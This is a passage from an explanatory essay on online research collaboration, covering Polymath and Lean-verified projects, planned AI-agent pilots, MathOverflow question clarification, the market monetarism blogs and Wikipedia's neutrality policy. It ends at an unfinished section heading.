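Other participants pointed to the method. Kalai told Browne that sharing half-baked ideas with the world does not work for everybody. Kittur called Polymath1 "a bit of a perfect storm", since it came when people were already experimenting with new ways of communicating online. He considered the blog comments inefficient because latecomers had to read through them in date order before they could contribute.

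An open collaboration does not always need a prominent host. In a comment on Kalai's anniversary post, a reader, Junyan Xu, pointed to the work on superpermutations, strings that contain every ordering of a set of symbols. For the symbols 1, 2 and 3, the string 123121321 contains all six orderings. People were working on longer cases in an online group and a shared code repository. They drew on an old proof from the anonymous forum 4chan, and someone had announced a new record in a YouTube comment. These sources carried little authority, but a reader can check a proof or a string without knowing who wrote it.

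Thomas Bloom's website of problems posed by Erdős also grew without being organised around a single leader's project. The site listed nearly 1,000 problems when Bloom added a comment feature in August 2025. Quanta Magazine reports that most comments were sporadic at first, perhaps an example or a remark that a problem looked hard, but that activity grew and a community formed. A visitor can choose from hundreds of problems and contribute to one without first reading a novel-length thread.

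### When a program checks each contribution

Polymath1 depended on people who could read each other's arguments. A proof assistant such as Lean reduces the need for this. The contributor writes the proof in a formal language and the program checks every step, so others can rely on the result without following the argument or knowing its author. Volunteers first collaborated in Lean mainly on proofs that mathematicians had already written on paper, such as the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. An organiser could divide the argument into small statements and let people choose which to formalise.

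Tao applied the same approach to new results. He has long thought that mathematicians could work with a broad community on less deep but still interesting problems, alongside work on the deepest ones, and that modern tools, including AI, are better suited to this kind of work. In 2024 he launched the Equational Theories Project to try this.

The project concerns rules for combining two things to get a third, as addition does with numbers. Under the commutative law, order does not matter, so x∗y always equals y∗x. Under the associative law, grouping does not matter, so x∗(y∗z) always equals (x∗y)∗z. The first law does not imply the second, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Let x∗y be the winner when x meets y, or x itself if both are the same. This operation is commutative because the order of the players does not affect the result. It is not associative, because if rock meets paper and the winner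 meets scissors, scissors wins, but if paper meets scissors first and the winner then meets rock, rock wins.

Tao and his fellow participants asked this question for every ordered pair of the 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) reports that they settled all 22,028,942 possible implications and verified the results in Lean. About 8.2 million were true and 13.9 million false.

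Participants could settle many of these questions together. If one law implies a second, and the second implies a third, then the first implies the third. A single counterexample can also rule out many implications. Suppose a small multiplication table obeys 100 of the laws and violates the other 4,594. Then none of the 100 implies any of the 4,594, which settles 459,400 questions. Participants searched through small tables by computer and used automated theorem provers to find proofs, and these conventional programs contributed far more than language models did. The remaining cases needed new constructions, which people discussed in an online chat before anyone formalised them.

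A stranger could join by choosing an open implication, writing a proof or counterexample in Lean and submitting it to the public repository. Organisers still managed the repository, but they did not have to judge the newcomer's competence or look for gaps in the argument. In Polymath1, by contrast, an unknown contributor needed the attention of someone like Gowers or Tao before an idea could have much effect.

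The choice of problem mattered at least as much as Lean. Each settled implication was part of the final answer, so any correct contribution was useful, and anyone could count how many implications remained. The density Hales-Jewett theorem offered neither advantage. Had Lean been in general use in 2009, it could have verified Dyer's results about coins, but it could not have shown whether they would help to prove the theorem. Tao also chose a problem with 22 million independent parts, whereas Gowers had deliberately looked for one that did not divide in this way.

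People must also check that the definitions given to a proof assistant express the intended problem, because Lean confirms only that a conclusion follows from them. This was fairly easy in the Equational Theories Project, where the laws are short equations, but elsewhere it can be most of the difficulty. When Kalai announced new experiments with AI in *Polymath News and AI* in April 2026, a stranger replied that a theorem certified by Lean had made obsolete the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture about the distribution of primes. Such a certificate could be genuine even if the theorem had nothing to do with the hypothesis.

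### Polymath with AI participants

Kalai's announcement concerned a pilot he was planning with Nissan Hajaj of Google Research and the physicist Ido Kaminer. *Polymath Plus AI* (Hajaj and Kaminer, 2026), a post written with Kalai, describes a blog project in which AI agents contribute to the comments. An organiser will post a problem and a link to the discussion so far, then invite each agent to reply, preferably in three or four paragraphs. An agent may offer a new idea, develop or criticise an existing one, give a proof or counterexample, or run a computer experiment. An agent with more to contribute should post several comments.

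Hajaj imagines four stages. At first, people would set up the site by hand and each agent would find its own way to comment. Later, agents would connect through a programming interface. Later still, AI systems would help write, review and moderate the content, eventually with specialised mathematical tools. The blog pilot covers only the first two stages. The April post sets out a plan and contains no results.

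Renaissance Philanthropy's *Polymath Plus* describes a separate project with a similar name. Its team includes Gowers and Dyer, who has since worked on mathematics courses and small Polymath projects for the learning company Brilliant. The team wants to use AI to manage discussions, contribute ideas and verify proofs, but the project description also reports no results.

Gowers has also suggested a new problem for a Polymath project, which Kalai notes has some AI component. *Group and semigroup puzzles and a possible Polymath project* presents Gowers's puzzles about strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. One rule might allow aba to become bab, and the reverse. Rewriting the first three letters of abab then gives babb, and rewriting the last three gives aaba, so all three strings are equivalent. The word problem is to find a method that always decides whether two strings are equivalent.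 For Artin-Tits groups, a large family defined by rules of this kind, mathematicians do not know whether such a method exists in general. A computer can easily check a proposed chain of rewrites, so the subject offers many small tasks with quick answers. Participants would still have to judge whether solving them brings anyone closer to a general method. Gowers and Tao relied on experience to answer that kind of question in 2009.

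AI participants would make that judgement more important. Polymath1's participants wrote a little over twenty comments a day and struggled to keep track of them. A group of agents could produce as many in a minute, and a proof assistant would reject only those that contained a faulty formal proof. At Hajaj's third stage, AI systems would also review the comments, and so take over some of the decisions about which ideas deserve attention. The organisers can compare a system's early choices with what later proves useful, as Kloumann and colleagues did with the highlights. Their plan does not yet include this test or any other measure of the pilot's success.

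## MathOverflow and questions that start out vague

The Polymath projects all began with a precisely stated problem. On MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, people also post questions that contain mistakes, leave out information or are too vague to answer. Other users have to work out what the question is before they can answer it. The site is a good place to see whether a group can start without a problem statement and develop one as it works.

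### What users may ask

A group of Berkeley graduate students started MathOverflow in 2009. It runs on the software of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. When a mathematician posts a question, any user can answer it, and readers vote questions and answers up or down. The votes count toward each user's public reputation score. People use short comments under each post to ask what the questioner means or point out a mistake. Users with a high enough reputation can edit other people's posts and vote to close a question to further answers.

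According to MathOverflow's *What topics can I ask about here?*, a question should relate to current research and have a specific answer. A typical question is whether a theorem still holds if an assumption is relaxed. The Simons Foundation's *The Global Math Commons* (2011) adds that a question should not be so hard that it amounts to a research programme. Users close homework questions, requests for an introduction to a whole subject, requests to check a proof and bare requests for the solution to a famous open problem. The designers of the site's software also deliberately kept discussion to a minimum, so the site is not a discussion forum.

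These rules exclude many questions on which mathematicians would disagree. The site allows some "soft" questions, which concern mathematics or the profession but have no mathematical answer, such as how to deal with a referee. According to the rules, these can be helpful but are "extremely tricky" to ask in a way that gets a useful response, and newcomers should stick to precise questions until they know the site. In *Soft questions*, someone asked whether a similar site for physics would welcome soft questions, and observed that on MathOverflow they regularly set off discussions about whether they were appropriate.

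Users have also disagreed about questions that do have definite answers. Under the site's original rules, open problems did not belong there. When a user copied these rules to the site's discussion forum (MathOverflow, 2013), the logician Joel David Hamkins commented that he had never really agreed with excluding open problems. He wrote that they vary continuously in difficulty and that users might solve some of them on the site. David Speyer noted that people were knowingly posting them anyway. A third user had always taken the rule as a ban on hard puzzles posed for their own sake. By January 2026 the rule covered only well-known open problems posted without a more specific question. Users disagreed about which problems belonged on the site even though they could normally agree on whether a proof was correct.

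### "Is the theory of categories decidable?"

In MathOverflow's early days, a user called A. Rex asked whether the theory of categories is decidable. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for joining one arrow to the next. For example, the objects could be sets and the arrows functions, and joining two arrows would mean applying one function and then the other. A theory is decidable if a computer program could take any statement in the theory's language and always work out, in a finite time, whether it is true. A. Rex had noticed that some standard theorems in category theory, such as the five lemma, seemed easier to prove by computer than by hand, and wondered whether a program could settle all statements of that kind.

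The question had no precise meaning because "the theory of categories" did not specify which statements the program would have to handle. They might concern only the objects and arrows inside a single category, or they might also mention sets, numbers and other categories, which would require the program to decide a large part of mathematics.

*Collaborative Problem Solving* (Tausczik, Kittur and Kraut, 2014) traces what happened next. A professor identified as PC commented that it was not obvious how to formalise the question, and that even a response that only made its logical meaning precise would be interesting. Hamkins posted the first answer. He thought the question had several reasonable interpretations, "totally different in nature", so he described two and answered both. François Dorais, another professor, replied that the question had made perfect sense to him, and wrote it out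 as a precise logical statement. Commenters discussed which axioms to use, and Dorais pointed to a page of a standard textbook that listed them. A. Rex then expanded the question to reflect this new understanding.

Hamkins agreed that this must be the best way to think about the problem and connected it to part of his earlier answer. Dorais objected that it was not that easy. For a few hours it was unclear which version of the question was correct, or whether Hamkins's original answer was sufficient. Eventually the two men posted solutions at the same time, based on the same idea.

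*Is the theory of categories decidable?* (2010), a blog post, reproduces what appears to be Hamkins's revised answer. Under the new formulation, a statement can mention only objects, arrows and how arrows join. No program can decide all such statements, and the proof uses groups. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, in which one can combine any two and undo any one. In a category with a single object, every arrow starts and ends at that object, so any two arrows can join. If one can also undo every arrow, the arrows form a group. A single sentence in the language of categories can express these two conditions. A program that decided every statement about categories could therefore decide any statement about groups, by checking whether the statement held in every category that met the conditions. Logicians already knew that no program can decide every statement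 about groups.

They knew it because one can express arithmetic in the language of groups. Alfred Tarski used the group of all rearrangements of the whole numbers, positive and negative. In this group, the operation "move every number up by *n*" can stand for the number *n*. Moving everything up by 2 and then by 3 moves it up by 5, so combining these operations corresponds to addition. Divisibility is harder to express. The rearrangement that moves every even number up by 2 and leaves the odd numbers alone gives the same result whether one does it before or after moving everything up by 2, 4 or 6, but not by 3. In general, *i* divides *j* exactly when every rearrangement that gives the same result before or after a move of *i* also does so for a move of *j*. One can define the rest of arithmetic in this way, and no program can decide all the statements of arithmetic.

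This settled the general question but not A. Rex's more specific one. The five lemma concerns abelian categories, in which one can, among other things, add and subtract arrows. An abelian category with one object has only one arrow, so the argument from groups does not carry over directly. Neither Hamkins nor Dorais was an expert in the area. A day later Bjorn Poonen, a professor who knew it better, posted an answer that explicitly built on theirs and solved the specific case. By then nine people had contributed, three of them with substantial solutions.

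The group worked out its problem statement during the collaboration, after Hamkins had already posted an answer. But PC had asked for a precise logical meaning, and the others could recognise one when Dorais supplied it. They could not use logic to determine whether A. Rex had intended that meaning, but A. Rex knew, and accepted it by editing the question.

Not every questioner can do this so easily. One professor told Tausczik and colleagues that people often aren't sure what they want to ask. In one case, he and others had pushed a questioner towards a nearby question they found more interesting, and tried to explain that it was the one really "lurking in his mind". They may have been right, but a group that clarifies a question this way can also replace it with one its members would rather answer. In the category discussion, Poonen prevented this by returning in his answer to the case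 A. Rex had originally asked about.

### What clarification does to the answers

To find out how often people collaborate in this way, Tausczik and colleagues drew questions at random from the site's September 2011 archive of 22,531 questions and kept the first 150 that met their criteria. Four people with undergraduate-level mathematics read the 737 contributions to these questions in posting order. At least three of them rated each contribution on how far it did each of five things. The researchers also interviewed 16 of the site's most active users, nine of them professors.

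They then tracked the score of the best answer to each question every hour for two days. The last column of the table gives the change in that score associated with each kind of contribution.

| Kind of contribution | Share of questions that had one | Change in the best answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Providing information | 91.3% | +0.35 in the same hour |
| Clarifying the question | 38.0% | −0.08 in the same hour, −0.08 in the next, +0.16 in the third |
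| Critiquing an answer | 45.3% | No clear change for two hours, +0.08 in the third |
| Revising an answer | 42.7% | +0.51 in the same hour |
| Extending an answer | 22.0% | +0.43 in the same hour |

Revising or extending somebody's answer was about as valuable as adding new information. This is some evidence of real collaboration, since MathOverflow could have worked just by showing each question to enough people that one of them could answer it alone. One frequent contributor said he usually did answer questions entirely on his own. Another compared his first attempt to a B-minus paper, which he raised to an A-minus after reading the comments.

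Clarifying a question lowered the best answer's score at first, probably because it revealed that existing answers addressed the wrong problem. The score recovered in the third hour, perhaps because somebody had revised an answer or posted a better one. Tausczik and colleagues conclude that every kind of contribution improved the solutions, but for clarification, the two early falls and the later rise roughly cancel out. The figures are stronger evidence that clarification temporarily disrupts a discussion than that it leads to a better answer.

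The effects are also smaller than they look because the figures, as the researchers define their measure, apply to a contribution with the highest possible rating. The average clarification was rated only 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it would have lowered the score by about 0.03 in each of the first two hours and raised it by about 0.06 in the third. Together, all five kinds of contribution explained 3.3 per cent of the variation in how scores changed.

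Votes are an imperfect measure of quality, although few people other than the site's users are qualified to judge the answers. Votes are particularly hard to interpret when the question changes, because users who vote before and after a clarification may be judging the same answer against two different questions. If the early voters had misunderstood A. Rex, a drop in the score of an answer they liked would have been a sign of progress.

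The researchers compared each question with itself over time, so the results do not simply reflect differences between good and bad questions. But an expert who arrives in the third hour may clarify the question and then answer it, so the figures cannot separate the effect of the clarification from the effect of the expert's arrival.

The selection of questions matters more for the problem of missing success criteria. The researchers kept research-level questions about a specific problem and excluded requests for known information, questions about careers or teaching, and questions that users had criticised as too easy. A vague mathematical question could still qualify, but most soft questions could not. The study therefore measures how people clarify questions that probably have a definite answer. It does not count how many questions stayed vague despite their efforts.

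The category discussion was also unusually collaborative. The median question had four contributors and one answer. Controlling for the amount of information people provided, questions with more clarification tended to have fewer extensions of answers, but A. Rex's question attracted plenty of clarification and plenty of extensions.

### Informal answers and mistakes

In *What does mathoverflow tell us about the production of mathematics?*, Martin and Pease (2013) examined the mathematical content of 100 questions about group theory, Ursula Martin's own field, from July 2010 and April 2011. In 36 of them, users asked whether a statement was true or under what conditions it would be. In 28, they described an object or phenomenon and asked what people knew about it, and in 14 they asked for examples. Users gave reasonable answers to 78 of the 100 questions and partial or otherwise helpful answers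 to another 12.

Unlike published proofs, the answers were usually facts or short chains of reasoning, often with a warning that they might be wrong. In 37 per cent of the discussions, somebody acknowledged a mistake, and people usually accepted the correction politely and fixed the error. Martin and Pease could not know how many mistakes went unnoticed.

A companion paper, *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (Martin and Pease, 2013), reproduces a typical exchange. Someone had asked about chains of groups, each contained in the next, and Derek Holt described how to make such chains as long as one likes. His method used an odd prime number. Forty-one minutes later Jack Schmidt asked why the prime had to be odd, and Holt agreed that it did not. Another participant, William DeMeo, wrote that he would take Holt's word for now and then convince himself that the method worked.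 He could accept an informal answer provisionally because he knew how to check it.

Martin and Pease attribute the site's effectiveness mainly to people sharing what they already know. They found references to published research in 56 per cent of the responses, often for a consequence that an expert could see but the paper did not state. Tausczik and colleagues emphasise building new solutions together, but they had excluded requests for known information, which Martin and Pease kept. People use MathOverflow both to do new mathematics and to find someone who has read the right paper. Someone who only needs a fact from a paper can get it without much collaboration.

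The high success rate also depends on what people choose to ask. Martin and Pease suggest that users had become good at picking questions that suited the site. They saw little work on forming new concepts and definitions, which takes mathematicians considerable effort when they develop new theories. They also saw little serious disagreement, and found more debate on the site's separate forum for discussing its rules and the profession.

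### How an example exposes two readings

Mathematicians often discover that they mean different things by the same word when somebody produces an awkward example. Martin and Pease connect this with the work of Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics who studied how arguments over counterexamples change definitions. His best-known case concerns polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. For a cube, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Leonhard Euler conjectured that the result is 2 for every polyhedron, but for a solid shaped like a picture frame it is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Mathematicians can accept the frame as a refutation of the conjecture or tighten the definition of a polyhedron to exclude it, and either way they learn that they had not agreed on what the word meant.

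The same thing happened in one of Tao's mini-polymaths, although the Olympiad's organisers word their questions carefully. The problem described a "windmill", a line that turns about one point of a set until it meets another, then turns about that one. Several participants pictured a windmill's sail and imagined a line extending from the point in only one direction. On that reading, an equilateral triangle with a fourth point at its centre was a counterexample to the statement they had to prove. Discussing the triangle revealed the misunderstanding. The group of 27 solved the problem in 74 minutes.

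Philosophers use counterexamples in much the same way, but they often cannot agree on whether a case is a counterexample. Everyone who calculates corners minus edges plus faces for the picture frame gets 0, so mathematicians can only argue about the definition. They can therefore find the source of a disagreement much more easily, even before they agree on what to do about it.

### What the participants already shared

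The category discussion suggests that a group can collaborate before it agrees on its problem. Hamkins and Dorais started with different understandings of the question and still built on each other's work. Clarification occurred in more than a third of the questions that Tausczik and colleagues studied, so A. Rex's vague question was not unusual.

But the participants agreed on a lot from the start. Martin and Pease estimate that the questions and answers in their sample assumed roughly the knowledge of someone with a PhD in group theory. Users know what a precise mathematical statement looks like, and once they have one, they rarely dispute what would prove it. This is the shared praxis that Nielsen describes, and on MathOverflow it helps people write the problem statement as well as judge the answers.

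Soft questions offer a rough way to tell how much this background matters. The same mathematicians read them, with the same votes and comments, but have no proof or precise statement to aim for. Judging by the site's warning to newcomers and the reports of repeated arguments, soft questions seem to cause much more trouble than mathematical ones, which suggests that a good procedure for clarifying questions is not enough. This evidence is thin, because none of these studies measured how soft questions fared and the software would hamper a long discussion even among people who agreed. It still favours the view that users can clarify a vague question largely because of the background they already share.

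A question on MathOverflow also has an owner, so when Dorais proposed a precise version, A. Rex could say whether it was acceptable. The central problem of a research field usually has no owner. If ten researchers each propose a different precise version, all ten may be clear, but nobody has the authority to choose one for the field. Agreeing on what a precise statement looks like would help the researchers compare the versions, but they would still need a way to choose.

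### The site in 2025 and 2026

The nonprofit corporation that has run MathOverflow since 2013 was still operating it in late 2025, according to MathOverflow's *Help center*. In January 2026, the site's rules still favoured precise research questions. The site had also added a policy on AI-generated text, which allowed AI more readily for polishing a user's own writing than for producing new content, and asked users to disclose it. Posting a lot of such text in a short time could break the rules even if the user had disclosed it and had used AI only to correct grammar.

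Stack Overflow, the network's site for programmers, has lost most of its activity. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports that new questions that month were 99.3 per cent below their March 2014 peak. This is weak evidence about MathOverflow, which serves a much smaller and more specialised group.

Mathematicians can now also take their questions to AI. For the article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at their international congress in Philadelphia in July 2026. A fair number said AI had helped with their research, though in limited ways.

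In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), 49 research mathematicians wrote 100 questions to test AI models. The organisers concluded that exercise-style questions based on published research had reached their limit as a test of the best models. Many MathOverflow questions are similar, since an expert can often answer them by drawing out a consequence of a published paper. A mathematician with such a question may no longer need to find that expert. But the Leipzig questions all had unique, well-defined answers from the start, so the test did not cover working out what a question means, as Dorais did for A. Rex.

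## Economics blogs and Wikipedia, where answers stay disputed

On MathOverflow, users rarely argue for long about an answer once somebody has made the question precise. Economists can argue for decades about a perfectly clear question, such as whether a central bank caused a recession, and Wikipedia's editors disagree about most of the things that divide the public. Both groups have still done a lot of collaborative work online. A group of economics bloggers developed a proposal for central banks that won serious attention, though it did not convince most other economists. Wikipedia's editors write joint articles on abortion and the Syrian civil war, under rules that do not require them to agree on who is right.

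### A blog about the recession

In February 2009 Scott Sumner, an economist at Bentley University, started a blog called The Money Illusion. The United States was in a severe recession, which most economists blamed on the financial crisis. They thought the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was doing a great deal to help, since it had cut interest rates almost to zero. Sumner argued that the Fed had kept money too tight, holding spending down.

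The dispute is partly about what low interest rates mean. Low rates make borrowing cheap, which looks like easy money, but they also occur when business is so bad that few people want to borrow. Sumner insisted in capital letters that interest rates are the price of credit, not of money. The blog post *taste of market monetarism* (2012) reproduces a passage in which one of his allies quotes this and calls the opposite view a very common fallacy among economists and laymen.

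Sumner preferred to judge policy by nominal GDP, the total value of what an economy produces in a year at that year's prices. It grows when people produce more and also when prices rise:

- An economy that makes 100 loaves and sells them at $1 each has a nominal GDP of $100.
- If it makes 102 loaves the next year and sells them at $1.03 each, its nominal GDP is about $105, a rise of 5 per cent.

He wanted the Fed to keep nominal GDP on a steadily rising path and to make up any shortfall, a policy economists call level targeting. On a path of 5 per cent a year, the economy in the example should reach $105 after one year and $110.25 after two. If it reaches only $101 in the first year, the central bank has to aim for growth of about 9 per cent in the second. Supporters hope that firms will expect this recovery and so cut fewer jobs when spending first falls.

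Some supporters would use a market to guide the policy. The central bank would offer to buy and sell contracts whose value depended on future nominal GDP, at a price based on the target. If traders expected nominal GDP to exceed the target, they would buy contracts, and the bank would automatically tighten monetary policy. If they expected it to fall short, they would sell contracts, and the bank would loosen policy.

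James Meade had proposed the target in the late 1970s, and economists discussed it over the next two decades, but the blog quickly gave it a new audience. Jeffrey Hummel, an economist who had not known Sumner's work before, wrote in Cato Unbound's *Explanation vs. Prescription* (2009) that the posts had attracted prominent macroeconomists from nearly every camp. He also called the business cycle the major unresolved problem in macroeconomics and noted that none of the competing theories had won a consensus.

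### How the bloggers became a school

Sumner's readers included economists who already held similar views. According to The Economist (2011), many of them worked at small universities far from the centre of the profession and had not realised that anyone agreed with them. They began answering one another in posts and comments. They included Nick Rowe in Canada, David Beckworth, Josh Hendrickson, Bill Woolsey, David Glasner and Marcus Nunes.

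Lars Christensen, chief analyst at Danske Bank in Denmark, was a regular commenter on these blogs. In September 2011 he published a 36-page paper on Nunes's blog that described the bloggers' ideas and named them market monetarism. The older monetarists, led by Milton Friedman, wanted central banks to control the quantity of money. The bloggers agreed that money drives total spending, but they used market prices to judge whether there was too much or too little money. In *Lars Christensen on Market Monetarism* (2011), Glasner thanked Christensen for distilling two or three years of debate. Before Christensen's paper, a newcomer had to piece the argument together from several sites.

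In *Market monetarism?*, Sumner was unsure about the name and asked the other bloggers what they thought. He also tried to list what they had in common. Nearly all of them opposed the Fed's decision to let nominal GDP fall sharply in 2009, favoured level targeting and distrusted interest rates as a target. They differed in their enthusiasm for futures contracts and in the models they used. Sumner admitted that it was "not clear what the essence" of the movement was, and added that nobody should try to enforce ideological uniformity.

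More than fifty comments followed. People suggested the names "new monetarism", "nominalism" and "Sumnerism". One commenter objected that Glasner was not a monetarist. Another reduced the school to two claims: that economists should explain the business cycle through the supply of and demand for money, and that central banks should target nominal GDP in some form. A reader called Martin pointed out that there had been little statistical work on the bloggers' use of market reactions. He thought they would probably have to develop a good method before anyone could test it rigorously.

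The bloggers could leave some disagreements open because they could recommend the same target without settling them. In *Reagan supply siders = market monetarists?*, Christensen suggested asking about American monetary policy before the Great Depression to find differences among them. Beckworth would argue that it had been too loose, and Sumner would reply that this might be true but was largely irrelevant to the present. Christensen placed himself somewhere between them.

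People without a public reputation could also contribute. Christensen ran a series in which a regular commenter, using the pseudonym Integral, reviewed academic papers. The first review, in *The Integral Reviews*, discussed a paper by Evan Koenig on monetary policy and the distribution of risk, which Christensen considered very important to the case for level targeting. Readers could compare the review with Koenig's paper without knowing who Integral was.

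### Influence without agreement

Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate with a widely read blog, linked to Sumner within a month of the first post but was sceptical. By late 2011 he was recommending a change of regime at the Fed and praising the focus on nominal GDP. That October Christina Romer, who had led President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, urged the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, in the *New York Times* to adopt the target. Bernanke told reporters in November that the Fed had discussed it. Officials decided against it, partly because they feared people would treat a temporary rise in inflation as permanent and set wages accordingly. A year later Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of Canada, spoke favourably of the idea.

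It is hard to say how much of this the blogs caused. Economists had known about the target for thirty years, and several years of weak growth had given central banks good reasons to review their methods. But the blogs put a detailed version of the proposal in front of people like Krugman when they were looking for one. Tyler Cowen, another prominent economics blogger, told The Economist that he could not go anywhere in the world of economics without hearing Sumner's name.

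Academic economists wanted more than blog posts. Critics said market monetarism had no active research agenda and neglected formal mathematical models. In *my journey into market monetarism* (2011), Beckworth replied that he and Hendrickson were working on several papers. One used models of how buyers and sellers find each other to explain what determines nominal income, and others used statistics to estimate the effects of changes in spending and in monetary policy. The effort to persuade the profession was therefore moving into ordinary research papers.

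A paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco later supported one part of the argument. It suggested that the equilibrium interest rate, roughly the rate that keeps an economy from overheating or slumping, might be minus 2.1 per cent. If actual rates were above that, policy was holding back spending even though rates looked low. A market monetarist post on Econlib, an economics website, treated the paper as a bombshell because nearly everyone had thought the bloggers crazy for saying that money was tight in 2008 and 2009. The post also argued that Fed policy had therefore quite plausibly caused the recession. A critic could accept that money was tight and still reject this conclusion, since the financial crisis may have pushed the equilibrium rate so low.

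Nielsen put economics near the border of the fields with a shared praxis, and Gilding understood him to be excluding "the better part" of economics. The bloggers' experience suggests that economists share more than that. Sumner wrote in Econlib's *summarizing my blogging* that he had built all his controversial ideas from standard textbook parts. He often quoted mainstream economists who disagreed with him and argued that his conclusions followed from what they had written. If he is right about this, both sides accept much the same models, and a critic can at least look for a faulty step in his argument.

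Economics blogs lack a final test. Nobody can rerun 2008 with a different Fed policy. If a country adopted a nominal GDP target and then avoided recessions, sceptics could point to everything else that had changed there. A futures market would show what traders expected nominal GDP to be, which might settle some arguments about whether money was tight, but it would not show that steadier nominal GDP prevents unemployment.

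Without that test, the bloggers developed a common vocabulary, several versions of a policy proposal and an audience that included central bankers, but they did not establish that the proposal was right. A decade after Christensen's paper, Sumner was still defending his ideas on Econlib (2021). He was replying to a review of his book by George Selgin, whom he had described in 2011 as sharing some of the school's views. This partly supports Nielsen, who expected collaboration to work only within camps when a field lacks common standards. The blogs did more to find people who already agreed than to create agreement. But outsiders such as Krugman read the posts and took up parts of the argument, so the camp was much less closed than the one Nielsen describes in string theory.

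### Wikipedia's substitute for agreement on truth

Wikipedia's editors cannot divide into camps so easily, because each subject has only one article. An early version of its neutral point of view policy is based on the expectation that people with nearly every view on every subject will eventually join Wikipedia. To avoid "endless edit wars", in which people keep undoing one another's changes, editors agree to present competing views fairly and not to assert that any of them is correct.

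Two other policies determine what can go into an article. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires editors to find a statement in a reliable published source before adding it, even if they are sure it is true. Whoever adds a disputed statement has to provide the source, and an exceptional claim needs several good ones. The no original research policy forbids editors from combining published sources into a conclusion that none of them states.

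Suppose a market monetarist and an economist who blames the banks are editing a Wikipedia article on the recession of 2008. They will not agree on its cause, but they can agree to write that Sumner blames the Fed while most economists at the time blamed the financial crisis, if reliable sources report both views. Under Wikipedia's policies, the space each view gets also depends on its prominence in reliable sources, not on how many editors hold it. The market monetarist cannot add a new argument of their own, even a decisive one.

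Wikipedia's editors judge a statement by whether a reliable source supports it and whether the article presents it fairly, rather than by whether it is true. An editor who could prove a theory that almost nobody believed would have to publish the proof elsewhere first. Polymath1's participants, by contrast, would have welcomed a proof from a stranger more than any other contribution.

Some editors have found this substitution uncomfortable. The verifiability policy used to describe the threshold for inclusion as "verifiability, not truth", a phrase that now appears only in a footnote. Wikipedia's essay *Verifiability, and truth* argues that content must also fit the known facts. The objection has some force, because an editor can follow the rules perfectly and still repeat a mistake that all the reliable sources make.

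Under these rules, editors still argue about which sources are reliable, how prominent a view is and whether a summary is fair. But these disputes are more manageable than the original one, because someone who thinks a view is prominent can cite textbooks that discuss it. The editors of an article cannot set aside the neutrality rule, even if they all want to. Administrators can lock a page or ban people who keep breaking the rules.

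### Do politically divided editors write better articles?

Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, studied whether people with opposing politics can work together under these conditions. They examined about 232,000 English-language Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They also estimated the politics of more than 600,000 contributors, according to the University of Chicago's *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*.

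As Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) explain in a preprint with the same title, they scored each editor by comparing how much text that person had added to articles in Wikipedia's categories for American conservatism and American liberalism. Someone who wrote only for the liberal articles scored close to −1, someone who wrote only for the conservative ones scored close to +1, and people who had contributed little to either stayed near 0. The researchers defined the polarization of an article's editors as the variance of their scores, or how widely they are spread. Four editors who all score 0 have a variance of 0, and so do four who all score +0.8. A group with two editors at −0.8 and two at +0.8 has a variance of 0.64.

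To measure quality, they used a program that Wikimedia's research staff had trained on editors' ratings. It assigns an article to one of six classes, from "stub" to "featured article", using only features of its content. Its rating matches the editors' 63 per cent of the time and is within one class of theirs 91 per cent of the time.

Articles with more polarized editors were of higher quality in all three subjects. The researchers controlled for article length, the numbers of edits and editors, the editors' experience and how far their average politics leaned to one side. A one-unit increase in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher quality rating by about 19 for political articles and about 2 for articles on the other two subjects.

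The figure of 19 is less dramatic than it sounds because it applies to a one-unit increase in variance. On a scale from −1 to +1, that would require a team to go from no spread to half its members at each extreme. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the researchers entered polarization into their calculation on this scale, an increase of 0.04 would raise the odds of a higher rating by about 12 per cent.

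They also looked at talk pages, where editors discuss changes to an article. The most polarized third of teams discussed a slightly narrower range of subjects than the least polarized third, but in considerably more varied language. Polarized teams argued more, but a program for detecting abusive comments found less hostility among them. These teams also cited Wikipedia's policies more often, especially those on neutrality and original research. One editor recalled a dispute about the word "refugee" that ended with legal arguments meant to convince an impartial observer. Another conceded that an intense conflict over an article related to homosexuality had improved the article. Things went worse when a lone editor tried to correct an article that a like-minded group controlled, and such conflicts often ended in bans.

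The measure of politics is rough. A liberal who regularly corrected articles about conservative broadcasters would count as a conservative. The researchers checked their scores by surveying 500 editors, of whom 118 replied, but only 28 American replies were usable for the main comparison. The scores correlated at 0.35 with the party these people named, so they contain some information about politics and a lot of noise.

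Misha Teplitskiy explained in the Nautilus article *Wikipedia and the Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* that the quality measure reflects what Wikipedians want from a good encyclopedia article, such as being readable, comprehensive and well sourced. Articles with these qualities may well be more accurate, but the researchers didn't check.

Shi and colleagues could not assign editors to articles at random either. People who choose to work with political opponents may be unusually patient, and may write better articles for that reason. The researchers think Wikipedia's dominance reduces this problem, because anyone who wants to influence what the public reads about climate change has to deal with the editors already there. That gives opponents a motive to stay, though the patient ones will probably still stay longest.

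The study is also weaker evidence that Wikipedia's rules help than that political diversity does. James Evans, one of the researchers, credited Wikipedia's success to a culture in which people can appeal to guidelines, but every team in the sample worked under the same guidelines, so the researchers could not compare them with similar teams that had none. Polarized editors may cite the rules because the rules help, or because they have more to argue about.

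Rules alone are not enough. Every edition of Wikipedia has a neutrality policy, but the policy does little good if the people who enforce it all want the same bias. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias to examine how a faction can take control of such a project. The researchers regard ideological divisions among the Serbian edition's editors as a strength, and cite Shi and colleagues in support.

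### Whether a procedure can govern research

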